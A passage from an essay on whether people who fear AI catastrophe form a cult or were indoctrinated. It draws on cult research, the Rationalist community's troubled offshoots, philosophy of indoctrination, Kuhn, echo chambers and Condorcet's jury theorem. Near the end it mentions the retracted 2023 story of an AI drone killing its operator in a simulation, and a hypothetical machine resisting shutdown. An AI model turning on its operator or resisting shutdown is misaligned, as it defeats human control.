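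Loading the language involves what Lifton calls the "thought-terminating cliché", a short, definitive-sounding phrase that is easy to memorise and repeat. His example is "bourgeois mentality", which Chinese officials used to dismiss anyone who wanted to express himself or hear the other side of a political question. Lifton concedes that every organisation has some language of this kind, so the test is whether people use the phrase to end discussion. When someone asks why a clever machine wouldn't see that murder is wrong, "orthogonality thesis" is a cliché in Lifton's sense if an advocate says it and changes the subject, but an ordinary technical term if the advocate goes on to give reasons. Critics can use "doomer", "science fiction" and "cult" to end discussion in the same way.

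In a later preface to *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism*, Lifton proposed three marks of a cult: a charismatic leader whom followers increasingly worship, patterns of thought reform like those in his list, and manipulation from above. According to *Dr. Robert J. Lifton's Criteria for Thought Reform*, any ideology can become totalist, but those with the most sweeping content and the most messianic ambitions are the most likely to. Few secular beliefs are more sweeping or messianic than the belief that humanity's survival depends on a few people's work in the next ten years.

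### Checklists, and a more neutral name

Counsellors who help former members and their families need something quicker to use. The sociologist Janja Lalich (2024) summarises each of Lifton's criteria in a few plain sentences. Under confession, for example, she writes that the group now owns the individual. Steven Hassan, a therapist who once belonged to the Unification Church, asks whether a group controls its members' behaviour, information, thought and emotion. The deprogrammer Rick Alan Ross's popular list of ten warning signs includes unaccountable authority, no tolerance for questions, secret finances, fear of conspiracies, the belief that nobody has a good reason to leave, and followers who never feel good enough.

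These lists are useful to a worried parent, but they work less well as definitions. None includes a threshold for how many signs make a group a cult, and most large organisations show one or two. Insiders can also judge their own group too kindly. A devout Mormon could go through the ten signs and sincerely explain that members may raise doubts with their leaders, that the leaders admit to mistakes, and that outsiders really did persecute the church.

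The lists have also missed a dangerous group. In November 1978 more than 900 members of the People's Temple died at Jonestown in Guyana, nearly 300 of them under seventeen. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, points out that the literature against cults had not featured the group before then. Its leader, Jim Jones, was an ordained minister of a respectable denomination. Afterwards journalists began to lump all the new religions together as "cults", and each came to be associated with the worst features of the others. Barker cites a survey, taken in Washington two months after the deaths, that asked about a cult the pollsters had made up. One person in ten claimed to have heard of it, and more than a quarter disapproved of it.

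Many scholars of religion now prefer "new religious movement" because of results like that. Campbell says that careless use of "cult" by the media and by groups' opponents has made the word increasingly hard to use in research. But the newer term makes a meditation class and a murderous commune sound alike. The word "new" is still somewhat informative. In *The Not-So-New Religious Movements*, Barker finds that young movements tend to have sharp boundaries, which soften as a second generation grows up and the movement adapts to the outside world.

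### Who joined the Moonies, and who stayed

After Jonestown, the popular explanation for why people joined such groups was brainwashing. Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, tested it on the Unification Church, the Korean movement whose members outsiders call Moonies. Most people who favoured the brainwashing theory had talked mainly to former members. Barker also studied current members and, more importantly, people who had attended the church's workshops and might or might not join. BRIN, a British archive of religious statistics, lists questionnaires from 224 British members, 217 people who attended workshops in the London area and 1,621 who applied to attend, all from 1978 and 1979. A public research council paid for the work.

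Barker (1984) published the results in *The making of a moonie*. The church's hosts never left guests alone and showered them with compliments; somebody in Liverpool told Barker that she had a beautiful nose. According to a review of the book in The Spectator (1984), these methods worked a bit, but not very well. Of the people who attended a two-day workshop, about 10% joined for more than a week, and about 4% were full-time members two years later. Because so few people joined and most of those who did left within two years, Barker concluded that mind control could hardly be an adequate explanation for membership.

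The psychiatrist Marc Galanter found much the same in a series of 21-day workshops, described in *Psychological induction into the large-group*. After the first two days, 71% of the participants left, and 9% eventually joined. The people who joined believed the church's teachings no more strongly than those who dropped out late, but they had weaker personal ties outside the church.

People who believe in mind control can reasonably reply that four in a hundred is a lot for a full-time commitment, and that a painkiller can work without relieving every headache. Barker's numbers refute the claim that some technique works on almost anyone. But they are consistent with heavy pressure that works on a few people who are lonely or have little to do, and Galanter's finding about outside ties suggests that something like this happens.

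Some of Barker's colleagues also objected to scholars attending conferences that the Unification Church paid for, a practice she defended. But her sympathies would have had little effect on a count of who came back on Monday. Former members have biases too. Barker cites repeated findings that people whom deprogrammers had seized and held until they gave up their faith condemned their old group much more harshly than people who had left on their own. The sociologist James Richardson adds that brainwashing is a convenient explanation for nearly everyone except the members, because it relieves the others of responsibility for what happened.

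Barker's study matters most to the dispute about AI because it includes the people who left. Suppose a thousand people attend a workshop and forty are still members two years later. The forty will agree about almost everything, mostly because the other 960 went home, but an observer who meets only the forty will suspect a very powerful method of persuasion. A similar study of the Rationalists would start with everyone who came to a first meetup or read a few of Yudkowsky's essays, including those who found the part about AI silly and never came back.

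### Leverage Research, Black Lotus and the Zizians

The most informative account of the small groups is *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025) by Ozy Brennan, a Rationalist who interviewed ten people associated with groups in or near the community. The community has produced perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, some of which did no harm. Brennan calls the bad ones "dysfunctional" to avoid arguing about the word "cult", and admits to being unusually close to the subject. The interviewees included Brennan's former partners and the father of a child's best friend. This closeness probably made their answers franker, but it may also have made some of Brennan's judgements kinder.

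Leverage Research fits most of Lifton's criteria. It was a research organisation that aimed to develop a complete theory of human psychology, and it lasted from 2011 to 2019, according to Laurenson's *The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0*. Its staff lived together, and mostly socialised and dated within the group. Leverage provided their meals, transport and therapy, and handled their mail. The research groups kept their work secret from each other, so the healthier ones couldn't act as a check on the rest. Together these arrangements amounted to a good deal of milieu control, although some of them were first adopted to save on rent.

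Confession was part of the method. In "debugging" sessions that could last for many hours, a trainer analyzed a colleague's mental problems. In "belief reporting", people resolved to tell the truth and then stated what they "really" believed. Someone who reported not loving a partner might end the relationship, even if the report came from a passing irritation. This is a clear example of Lifton's "doctrine over person". His "sacred science" doesn't fit, because the researchers noticed that their main theory, Connection Theory, didn't explain everything, and they looked for other models. Unfortunately, the search led them to the occult. "Demons" started as a metaphor for mental habits that pass from one person to another, but many researchers came to take the occult literally. By the end, factions were fighting each other with rituals.

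Leverage lacked a worshipped leader, one of Lifton's three marks of a cult. Brennan's interviewees insisted that there was no single wrongdoer. The trainer who broke someone down for six hours was also having panic attacks from her own sessions. A definition that requires a worshipped leader would exclude Leverage, though it was more controlling than many groups that have a guru.

Black Lotus, a Burning Man camp, did have a leader, who built a metaphysical system out of a tabletop role-playing game. Because he supposedly understood the system best, he had a lot of power over the others. He taught that all human choices had hidden selfish motives, and dissected the behaviour of any outsider members might admire. One interviewee thought this teaching did more lasting harm than the sexual boundary violations or the pressure to take drugs.

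When a member of Black Lotus objected to the leader's behaviour, the leader would ask several other followers to look into it. If three of them thought he was in the wrong and the fourth sided with him, he sent the fourth to talk to the objector. The objector heard what sounded like a friend's independent opinion and never learned that three other friends had the same doubts. This is both milieu control and mystical manipulation, and it helps explain how a group can manufacture agreement.

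The Associated Press, in *Judge allows members of Zizians group to work together on defense* (2026), calls the Zizians a "cultlike group" of young, highly intelligent computer scientists with radical beliefs about veganism, gender identity and AI, and links them to six deaths. Kay (2026), reviewing a book about them in *Zizians*, counts eight. WHYY's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026) reported that seven members were in jail in three states, all awaiting trial, and Fortune (2026) reported in February that one of them had made bail. Prosecutors in Vermont are seeking the death penalty for a member who, according to CBS News, has pleaded not guilty to murder.

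Their case fits Lifton's criteria less well than one might expect. Members did isolate themselves, and Brennan's interviewees said the main sign of somebody joining was a disappearance from the internet for a few months. But Brennan is convinced that the violence came from the group's belief in an obscure version of decision theory (the study of rational choice), under which one should always escalate when threatened. Members had argued for it seriously for years before anybody was hurt. One man whom prosecutors accuse of killing a witness seems to have had little contact with the group's central figure, Jack "Ziz" LaSota, beyond reading LaSota's blog. If so, nobody controlled what he read or made him confess anything, and in Stark and Bainbridge's terms he was part of an audience cult. Brennan couldn't interview former Zizians, because there aren't any, and admits that any account of the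 group's inner life is speculative.

Most of the interviewees said something similar about their own groups. Isolation made things worse, but they thought the beliefs themselves were the main problem. This is uncomfortable for people who defend the Rationalists by saying that a few manipulators abused some vulnerable followers.

Brennan thinks belief in AI catastrophe contributed to the harm. People who expect humanity to die soon but lack the skills to help prevent it may join any project that promises them a part in the rescue. The stakes also make small things seem enormous, so people can spend hours on what it meant that somebody took the last chip. If they believe their leader is a genius who could save the world once he stops being depressed, no sacrifice to improve his mood will seem too great to them.

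But other groups held the same belief and did well. Benton House, the first Rationalist group house, recruited talented young people to work on saving the world. Mike Blume arrived there depressed, lonely and unemployed. He told Brennan that he used to get out of bed by reminding himself that the future of the observable universe depended on it. He then learned to program, and he now has an ordinary job and gives money to charities for AI safety and global health. The Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches workshops on clear thinking, mostly tested its techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour at a time and dropped the techniques that didn't help. Even at Leverage, the people launching a cryptocurrency stayed more normal than the people debugging each other.

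Belief in AI catastrophe doesn't separate the groups that went wrong from those that didn't. According to Brennan, the best predictor is whether members spent their days on tasks that could visibly fail or on long, tense conversations about each other. This comparison relies on a few groups and on people's memories. The conversations may also be partly a symptom, since a group that is already going wrong may retreat into them. It is also hard to tell whether half a dozen bad groups is a lot, because nobody seems to have counted how many a community of this size usually produces. One interviewee suggested that Rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, but that their dysfunction is more interesting. The Bay Area also had plenty of intense psychological groups before the Rationalists arrived.

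### The Rationalists of the Bay Area

A critic could cite many features of the wider community in calling it a cult. Many members live in shared houses or near each other. Alexander scored communities on how tight-knit they are, and gave the Amish ten out of ten and the Rationalists five. He mentioned that he lives on a street with five other Rationalist families and a tiny school. The community's founding text is the *Sequences*, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on how to think, and Yudkowsky is the obvious central figure. Members also think the world may end.

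They also have a ritual, the Secular Solstice. Duncan describes the one held in December 2025, when nearly 500 people gathered in a Berkeley music hall with a band and a choir of twenty-eight. The lights went down one by one, and at the darkest point the organiser, Raymond Arnold, told the audience that he didn't think humanity was going to make it. Arnold has described his role in the community as "village priest". *Rationalist community* records that Greg Epstein, a scholar of religion, considered the money at stake and the influence of the group's eccentric vision and asked the New York Times "how much more cult-y does it have to be".

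Several of Brennan's interviewees went further and said the *Sequences* supply the raw material for a cult. The essays implicitly promise that there is an art of thinking better, that Yudkowsky's circle has found it, and that whoever learns it can join a small elite that shapes the future. Brennan says the promise is false, and that many of the people it attracts want an authority to perfect their minds and give them a part in the plan. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor told Brennan that Rationalists distrust ordinary experts but don't always think for themselves: "They do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities."

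Yudkowsky does not fit the role of cult leader well, however. Brennan reports that he has stayed out of every effort to build the community, from Benton House to the organisation that now runs LessWrong. Brennan adds that he surrounds himself with people who disagree with him and rarely tells his fans to do anything except read his fiction. The community has no office that admits or expels members, and people who lose interest call themselves "post-rationalists" and often keep their friends. Duncan, who is no admirer, says that the people in his story are a social scene, not a secret society.

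Lifton's criteria give a mixed result. Milieu control is mostly missing, since members spend much of their time online and read their critics closely, though someone whose job, home and partner all come from the same circle has good reasons not to fall out with it. Members share a higher purpose, but no leader stages seemingly spontaneous events in its name. The demand for purity exists in a mild form, since many members feel guilty about not being rational or altruistic enough. Members like to admit their biases and mistakes in public, some of them too much, but nobody forces them to make false confessions.

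The community partly meets the "sacred science" criterion. Its members tend to think that they reason better than everyone else, which makes it easy to dismiss an objection as a failure of rationality. But they don't treat Yudkowsky's premises as beyond question, as Soares's debate with Aaronson over the orthogonality thesis shows. Their language is certainly loaded with jargon, but whether it stops people thinking varies from speaker to speaker. "Doctrine over person" slightly resembles the Rationalist virtue of "taking ideas seriously", which means acting on whatever follows from one's beliefs, however odd it feels. Brennan notes that the same virtue helped Rationalists take COVID-19 seriously early on. The community doesn't meet the last criterion, since nobody in it claims to decide who may exist.

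Members have tried to measure how cult-like Rationalism is. The LessWrong essay *Yes, Rationalism is a Cult* responds to an earlier post that conceded only one of the ten warning signs, the feeling of never being good enough. The essay defines a cult as an ideology that wins support by keeping its inconsistencies out of sight, and gives Mormonism nine out of ten, Rationalism five and mathematics zero. It objects that LessWrong gives established users more voting power, which pushes some unwelcome ideas out of view, and that effective altruists recruit with a drowning-child thought experiment that leads people to give away money against their deeper values. It treats these as side effects of otherwise useful practices and doesn't accuse anyone of planning them.

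Commenters objected that this definition makes every group a cult, including the supermarket chain Safeway, which falsely claims to have the best deals. The author more or less agreed, but replied that a supermarket can waste twenty dollars, while Rationalism can change someone's career. Those higher stakes are a sensible reason to examine Rationalism more closely, but they have nothing to do with hidden inconsistencies. Another commenter had a better idea of what to look for, arguing that cults teach people to believe what the leader says and what everyone else believes. Rationalists are a close-knit group with a list of widely held but unproven beliefs, so the commenter concluded that some of this must be going on. The commenter thought the community was nowhere near a full cult, but said that even an average amount of cultishness is too much for people whose purpose is to find the truth.

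A commenter on *Zoe Curzi's Experience with Leverage Research*, a former member's account, ranks organisations differently, by how far they distort their members' sense of reality. Leverage scores about nine, and no other organisation in or near the community scores more than seven. None of these scales has a unit, and everyone scoring knows the groups personally. But the order is plausible, and it matches Brennan's account. Whatever was wrong with Leverage was much milder in the community around it.

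Bill Benzon wrote about fear of AI doom as a cult, but later came to think the label explains little. I expect anyone who has read Brennan's interviews would agree.

Once we know that a group's members live together, have no friends outside the group and spend ten hours at a time discussing each other's motives, calling it a cult adds no information about why they hold their beliefs.

### Everyone who thinks AI could be catastrophic

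The people worldwide who fear an AI catastrophe aren't a group in any of these senses. They have no leader, no membership and no common home, so Stark and Bainbridge's classification of organisations doesn't apply to them. They include Hinton and hundreds of the researchers in the 2024 survey, most of whom have presumably never met. According to Duncan, after Coxon resigned, more than two dozen members of Congress said that something had to be done.

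Lifton's criteria fail too, nearly all of them because these people have no shared environment that anyone could control. Nobody hears their confessions or decides what they may read, and many have never used jargon such as "instrumental convergence". Of the features that make the Bay Area community look like a cult, they share only the expectation of disaster, and millions of people expected a nuclear war in the 1960s without belonging to any such group.

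A critic can still say that the worriers caught their belief from a cultish core in Berkeley, but the word "cult" can't establish that.

The belief may also produce more bad groups as it spreads. A commenter on *Is Rationalism a Religion?* remarks that a worldview about preventing an imminent apocalypse is extremely easy to weaponise, which agrees with Lifton's view of messianic ideologies. If a hundred million people come to take AI catastrophe seriously, some of them will be lonely and desperate to help, and somebody will offer them a house and a part in saving the world. This is a good reason to watch such groups, even if the danger from AI is real.

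### Cults that are right

Whether a group is a cult does not determine whether its beliefs are true. Ancient writers describe the followers of Pythagoras as a secretive brotherhood who revered their master and refused to eat beans, but the theorem about right-angled triangles that bears his name is true. European physicians had no guru or compound and argued with each other constantly, yet they mistakenly bled their patients for some two thousand years.

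We believe the Pythagorean theorem because anyone can check the proof, whatever the habits of the Pythagoreans were. Nobody can yet check the argument about superintelligence that way, so it matters more whether the people who accept it could have heard a good objection, and what they stood to lose by agreeing with that objection. Leverage and Black Lotus did badly on both counts. The wider community does much better at giving members access to objections than at leaving them free to agree, since a member can read any critic but may have a landlord, an employer and a spouse who all think the critic is wrong.

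Brennan advises people in this position not to accept something just because everyone around them does. They should check the argument themselves, or ask someone outside their circle of friends whom they didn't meet through that circle. Brennan also tells them to trust a chain of reasoning less the longer and more abstract it gets, particularly if it concludes that something is so important that nothing else matters. Pinker has been making almost the same complaint since 2023, but Brennan is a Rationalist addressing other Rationalists.

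## What indoctrination is and how it differs from training

People can indoctrinate each other without forming a cult, and critics often accuse ordinary schools of it. *The Great Indoctrination Re-construction Project* (Lang, 2007) reports that until the 1910s or so, English speakers used "indoctrination" and "education" to mean much the same thing. The word became an insult after John Dewey and other progressive educators attacked teaching that demands docility from children. The Catholic educator W. I. McGucken still used it in the old sense in 1937. He pointed out that nobody objects when schools indoctrinate children with the multiplication table and the principles of chemistry, and he saw no reason to apologise for doing the same with ideas about God.

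Most people feel that being taught a creed differs from being taught the multiplication table, but the difference is hard to define. It matters to Pinker's charge because AI risk advocates did learn a good deal from each other, as doctors and engineers also do in their training.

### Content, method, intention and outcome

The content of a lesson is a poor test of whether it is indoctrination. Ranalli (2022), in *Indoctrination*, describes a popular theory that teachers indoctrinate when they teach an ideology, as in a course that presents Marxism as established fact. But a civics teacher who explains why democracy is just also promotes an ideology, and few people would call that indoctrination. The philosopher R. M. Hare objected that a test of content presupposes a right doctrine and a teacher who knows what it is. The philosopher Thomas Green thought that a teacher could indoctrinate pupils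 even with the truth, in which case "they will not know that it is the truth". Anyone who applied this test to the dispute about AI would first have to settle whether the advocates' doctrine is reasonable, and the question of indoctrination would then hardly matter.

Other philosophers identify indoctrination by the teacher's methods. According to Ben Spiecker, indoctrinators appeal to an absolute authority, hide relevant evidence and ignore critical questions. A school that punishes pupils for questioning God's existence is a clear case. But Hare noted that teachers also drill the multiplication table uncritically, and Green gave the example of parents who teach a toddler to avoid hot stoves without waiting for the child to weigh the evidence. Green accepted such shortcuts if the teacher later gives reasons.

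A test based on teaching methods also misses some real indoctrinators. Eamonn Callan and Dylan Arena, whom Ranalli quotes, observe that the most flagrant indoctrinators teach plenty of arguments, including the standard refutation of each heresy, and that some of their victims volunteered. So the fact that Rationalists argue a lot doesn't by itself show that they aren't indoctrinated.

Ivan Snook instead defined indoctrination by the teacher's intention, which is that pupils believe something "regardless of the evidence". If two history teachers make their classes memorise the same page about a revolution, one to prepare them for an exam and the other so that they will go on believing it whatever they read later, only the second is indoctrinating them by Snook's definition. But the definition can fail to cover sincere believers. A teacher who grew up inside a doctrine may think the evidence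 for it is overwhelming, want pupils to believe it for that reason, and still turn out pupils who can't imagine that it is false.

The remaining option is to define indoctrination by its outcome. Harvey Siegel allows that a teacher may indoctrinate through bad intentions, bad methods or a routine disregard for whether the lessons are justified. In each case the teacher suppresses the pupils' own evaluation and fosters a "non-evidential style of belief". Callan and Arena also locate the harm in closed-mindedness. Ranalli's example is an ISIS instructor whose recruits learn to ignore good reasons to consider other possibilities. Green wrote that indoctrinated people "use reason as a weapon under the illusion that they are seriously inquiring". These accounts have trouble with someone who learned at school that the Earth is round and now refuses to listen to a flat-earther. That person is dogmatic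 in a way, but it is hard to see what harm the school has done.

All four accounts focus on a teacher and a pupil. Rebecca Taylor, a philosopher of education, thinks this is too narrow. She argues that indoctrination happens in a whole system of people with authority, who together produce or reinforce closed-mindedness. If the teacher, the minister and the newspaper editor in a town each mention only one side of a war, none of them does much harm alone, but a child there may never learn that another side exists. Taylor also counts lost understanding as a harm, so a pupil who holds a true belief without understanding why it is true may still have been harmed.

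Carreon (2023), in *A method-based corruptionist account of indoctrination*, replies to Taylor that a practice can be indoctrination regardless of what anyone intended and even if nobody ends up closed-minded. Snook's account is too narrow because it excuses anyone with good intentions, while Taylor's is so broad that almost every childhood includes some indoctrination, since most children hear mainly good things about their own country's way of life.

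### Four learners

Four hypothetical people are learning different things. A seven-year-old memorises the answers in a catechism. Her teacher wants her faith to survive anything she may hear later and describes doubt as a temptation. A medical student learns which microbe causes which disease and hears about miasma, the bad air that doctors once blamed for epidemics, only as a historical mistake. A physics student works through forty problems on Newton's laws and checks his answers at the back of the book. A programmer who has just moved to Berkeley reads Yudkowsky's *Sequences* and discusses them every week with nine other people, seven of whom already think that AI could kill everyone.

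Is it indoctrination?

| Account | Catechism | Germ theory | Physics problems | *Sequences* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Yes | No | No | Only the disputed parts |
| Method | Yes | Partly | Partly | Mostly no |
| Intention | Yes | No | No | Probably not |
| Outcome | Too early to tell | Probably not | Probably not | Too early to tell |
| Social setting | Yes, if home and school agree | Possibly | Possibly | Depends on the rest of her life |

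Judged by method alone, the physics student strangely comes out worse than the programmer. He accepts Newton's laws on the authority of the book and the lecturer. The *Sequences* argue for their claims at great length, and the group meets to discuss them. If only method mattered, physics departments would be more worrying than Rationalist study groups. Callan and Arena's observation suggests that this test fails because it ignores which arguments a reader sees. When all the arguments come from one side, along with that side's replies to the objections it has chosen, a reader can become very good at defending a view without ever having tested it.

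If we judge indoctrination by content, the answer changes from one Tuesday to the next. Some of the essays explain probability theory and well-known experiments on bias, which are no more ideological than the physics problems. Others defend the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics or the danger of AI.

Judging by outcome takes time, since many people who could recite a catechism at seven are atheists at thirty. The medical student will probably dismiss anyone who denies that germs cause disease, but the profession she is joining has revised its doctrine when the evidence required it. In 1982 the neurologist Stanley Prusiner proposed that a misshapen protein, with no genes, could transmit disease. Many of his colleagues scoffed, but he won a Nobel Prize for the work in 1997.

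To apply Taylor's account to the programmer, we would look at their life outside the Tuesday discussion. A weekly discussion has little influence on someone whose job and friends are elsewhere, but much more on someone who lives and works with the group.

Accounts of indoctrination reach such different verdicts that both critics and defenders of the Rationalists can usually find one that supports their side. *The Limits of Indoctrination Talk* (2026), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, expresses doubt that philosophers can settle accusations of indoctrination by drawing up criteria and applying them. Lang goes further and suggests that the criteria were built to defend the liberal ideal of an individual who reasons independently.

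The choice is easier for an outsider who only wants to know how much weight to give the advocates' agreement. That person needs to know whether the believers would have noticed if they were wrong, so the outcome of the teaching matters most. The teacher's intentions hardly matter, because a kind teacher's closed-minded pupil is no more reliable than a cynical teacher's.

Outcomes can take years to appear, but a critic can check a doctrine straight away for what Ranalli, in the paper *Closed-minded belief and Indoctrination*, calls "epistemically insulating content". A doctrine has such content if it includes the rule that seriously considering the alternatives is morally or intellectually wrong. Unlike a physics textbook, a catechism that makes doubt a sin contains such a rule.

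The *Sequences* mostly work against indoctrination. They tell readers to attack the weakest points of their own beliefs, and one essay warns that every cause tends to turn into a cult. The essays on quantum mechanics are less reassuring, because Yudkowsky argues in them that many-worlds is so clearly the best interpretation that physicists' failure to agree on it exposes a flaw in how scientists reason. He doesn't forbid listening to physicists, but a reader who accepts his argument also learns that an amateur can safely overrule a whole profession, and will find it easier to overrule another.

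### Dogma in the training of scientists

Thomas Kuhn, the historian who popularized the term "paradigm", made the strongest case against treating shared doctrine as a warning sign. In "The Function of Dogma in Scientific Research", read at Oxford in 1961 and published in 1963, he argued that scientific training is dogmatic and that science is better for it. Students learn from textbooks, solve problems closely modelled on ones already solved, and seldom read original research before their doctorates. Schindler's *Normal Science* quotes Kuhn as writing that they are "neither invited nor equipped to evaluate" the tradition they are joining. The blog Clerestory quotes him calling this education narrow and rigid, "probably more so than any other except perhaps in orthodox theology".

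Kuhn thought the rigidity helped because people who have stopped arguing about foundations can put all their effort into details, and they don't give up on a theory too early. For about sixty years after Newton published his theory, astronomers couldn't make it fit the motion of the moon, and some proposed changing the law of gravitation. A solution found in 1750 didn't require changing the law.

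A second, less obvious benefit is that a detailed set of expectations makes it easier to notice when nature doesn't meet them. By 1859 astronomers had worked out the consequences of Newton's theory precisely enough to detect an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century. Explaining that drift later became one of the first successes of Einstein's theory of gravity. If astronomers had all still been debating what gravity is, they would probably have missed it. *Popper, Kuhn, Lakatos and Aim-Oriented Empiricism* (2012) accepts part of this case and criticizes Karl Popper, Kuhn's most famous critic, for ignoring it.

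Ludwik Fleck, a Polish microbiologist, had made a similar point in 1935. He used the term "thought collective" for a group of people who exchange ideas and come to share a trained way of seeing. A beginner at a microscope sees smudges where a bacteriologist sees a species, and at first has to take the bacteriologist's word for what is there. Fleck thought that any introduction to a science includes a stage of purely dogmatic teaching. Wray (2024), in *"Textbook Science" before and after Structure*, uses Fleck's account of how textbooks hold scientific groups together to explain why Kuhn thought textbooks drive research.

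If Kuhn and Fleck are right, some of our most reliable knowledge comes from people who went through a rigid initiation and emerged with the same doctrine and vocabulary. A shared doctrine and vocabulary among AI risk advocates would then be very little evidence of indoctrination.

Popper called the scientist in Kuhn's account "a victim of indoctrination" and thought that such people would endanger civilisation if they were typical. His complaint about the training doesn't explain why it has worked so well.

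Schindler has a better reply. He concedes that students accept theories on authority, but argues that working scientists keep a theory because it has succeeded and nobody has a better one. Benjamin Franklin's account of electricity won people over in the 1740s because it explained nearly all the known effects, while each of its rivals explained only some. Kuhn himself insisted that "nature cannot be forced into an arbitrary set of conceptual boxes". He also seems to have regretted the word "dogma". He forbade anyone to reprint the 1963 paper, and would attend a 1965 conference only if the organisers removed the word from the title of his session. Toulmin, a philosopher who took part in that debate, thought Kuhn's position had changed significantly since the 1963 paper.

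The physics student and the child learning the catechism may have quite similar lessons. The difference lies mostly outside the classroom, where experiments can show that the physicists are wrong, though such tests can take a long time. Copernicus's system implied that the nearer stars should appear to shift slightly as the Earth moves, and nobody observed the shift until 1838, 295 years after he published. Many astronomers believed him long before that, but they knew which observation was missing, kept looking for it, and could meanwhile check their predictions of the planets against the sky.

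Kuhn's defence of dogma therefore fits the physics student much better than the programmer. In his account, rival schools compete until one has a striking success, and the field adopts narrow training only after that. The programmer has a narrow reading list, but it comes from a school that has not yet faced its decisive test.

However, a field needn't be settled before someone writes a textbook on it. *On the Utility of Textbooks in Understanding the Renaissance of General Relativity* (2026) cites historical work on early quantum textbooks, which physicists wrote while the theory was still in crisis and which contributed to research. Yudkowsky's decision to write a long introduction to an unfinished subject was therefore not suspicious. But the quantum physicists could check their ideas against measurements of light from atoms, so they could find a mistake in a textbook within a few years.

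### Not hearing critics, and not trusting them

Whether the programmer would notice a mistake also depends on how her group treats outsiders. C. Thi Nguyen's *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* distinguishes two situations that people often confuse. In an *epistemic bubble*, members don't hear from some people, often by accident. Nguyen imagines getting all his news from clever friends who study opera and ballet, and so missing both the latest in rap and his country's slide into fascism. In an *echo chamber*, members may hear outsiders but have learned in advance to distrust them. They trust each other far more than anyone else, and to belong they have to share the group's core beliefs, which include reasons to distrust everybody who doesn't hold them.

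Suppose a friend who designs chips tells the programmer that people would have time to react to a superhuman AI, because it would still need factories, which take years to build. If the programmer is in a bubble, she has never heard this argument and has no reason to think her friend is a fool. She will be surprised, she will raise it on Tuesday, and she may well become less worried.

If she is in an echo chamber, her group has already warned her that people in the chip business say this sort of thing because they can't face the truth. Her friend has now said what the group predicted, so an objection that would correct her if she were only in a bubble can instead strengthen her trust in the group. The philosopher Endre Begby calls this kind of advance warning "evidential preemption". Nguyen illustrates it with a cult leader who teaches that ghosts from Mars control everyone outside the group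 and will make them call it a cult. When outsiders do call it that, the followers have a new reason to trust the leader.

Rationalists read their critics closely, which is good evidence that they aren't in a bubble but almost no evidence about whether they're in an echo chamber. Nguyen makes this point against studies that found liberals and conservatives visit the same news sites and concluded that echo chambers don't exist.

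It can be hard to tell an echo chamber from a group that has heard an objection many times and has a good answer, because members of both will be unsurprised and unmoved. One clue is whether they reply about the factories or about the chip designer. A researcher could also show members the same written objection, attributed to an admired insider for half of them and to a well-known critic for the other half, and ask how strong it is. Some difference between the two groups' ratings would be reasonable, because people earn trust by being right, but a very large difference would suggest an echo chamber.

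Nguyen thinks distrusting most people is sometimes right, as it would have been for an opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany. When such distrust is a mistake, people other than AI risk advocates can also make it. Listeners learn from Cegłowski's story about the robed visitors with an answer to every question to treat a persuasive argument as a sign of danger. Someone who believes the story will take good answers from the advocates as confirmation of what Cegłowski said about them, which is how Begby's preemption works.

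### What the shared phrases can show

In *The Stability of Beliefs*, Polanyi (1952) distinguishes two ways of holding a belief. People hold some beliefs by professing them, as churchgoers do when they recite the Apostles' Creed. They hold others implicitly, by relying on a framework through which they interpret all their experience. Polanyi thought the growth of science and philosophy had shaken professed beliefs. Such beliefs are vulnerable because an opponent can quote and attack them.

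Terms like "orthogonality thesis" and "P(doom)" are explicit parts of the doctrine. If Hanania is right that some members assume, without realizing it, that intelligence is a single scale, then their framework also includes an assumption that no list of catchphrases will contain. Critics who collect the phrases may be studying the part of the doctrine that members could most easily be talked out of.

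The phrases do show contact, since someone who talks about paperclip maximisers has almost certainly read or met someone else who does. But people may learn the phrases and form the belief at different times. A researcher who became alarmed on her own, after a week with a new model, would soon pick up the vocabulary because she would need it to talk to other people who were alarmed.

Shared mistakes are much better evidence of copying than shared jargon or shared correct beliefs. Scholars who edit ancient texts learn little when two manuscripts agree on the correct word, but if both contain the same odd mistake, one scribe probably copied the other, or both copied a third. A critic could look for similar mistakes among the advocates. In 2023 news spread that an AI-controlled drone had killed its operator in a US Air Force simulation. The colonel who had told the story then explained that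 he had misspoken and that it was only a thought experiment. If advocates had still been citing the simulation as real a year later, that would have shown they were repeating each other without checking.

A person can also use the right phrase without understanding it. "Fake Explanations" (2007), one of the essays in the *Sequences*, describes physics students who feel a metal plate beside a radiator and find that the side nearest the heat is cooler. They offer convection and other scientific-sounding explanations, but the real cause is that the instructor turned the plate around just before they came in.

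The same kind of trick question would catch an advocate who has merely learned the phrase "instrumental convergence". If asked about a machine whose only goal is to be switched off by midnight, that advocate will say that the machine will resist being switched off.

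## When agreement among believers is evidence

An advocate who has checked an argument for mistakes adds evidence, even if his teacher sent him to it, while one who has learned only a phrase adds nothing to what his teacher already said. We can use probability theory to estimate this difference roughly and to identify what an outsider would need to find out about a community before giving its agreement any weight.

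### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, calculated how reliable a majority is when each member is only moderately reliable. If each juror has a 70% chance of reaching the right verdict, the majority in a group of three has a 78% chance, and the majority in a group of eleven has a 92% chance. *Jury theorems* separates two conclusions that people draw from such results: that larger groups are more reliable than smaller ones, and that the chance of a correct majority approaches certainty as the group grows.

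The theorem applies to yes-or-no questions and assumes that the jurors are competent and independent. Jurors are competent if each is more likely than not to be right. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Marquis de Condorcet’s Jury Theorem and Democracy* (2022) explains independence as each juror examining the evidence and deciding alone. The mathematical condition is a little different. It requires that once we know the right answer, one juror's verdict doesn't help us predict another's. Competent jurors can meet this condition and still agree often, simply because each is often right.

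If each juror is wrong more often than right, adding jurors makes the majority less likely to be correct. Eleven jurors who are each right 30% of the time produce a correct majority only 8% of the time. So a community can't cite the theorem in its own favour until it has some reason to think its members are right more than half the time on this sort of question. Neither believers nor skeptics can be tested on past superintelligences, because there haven't been any.

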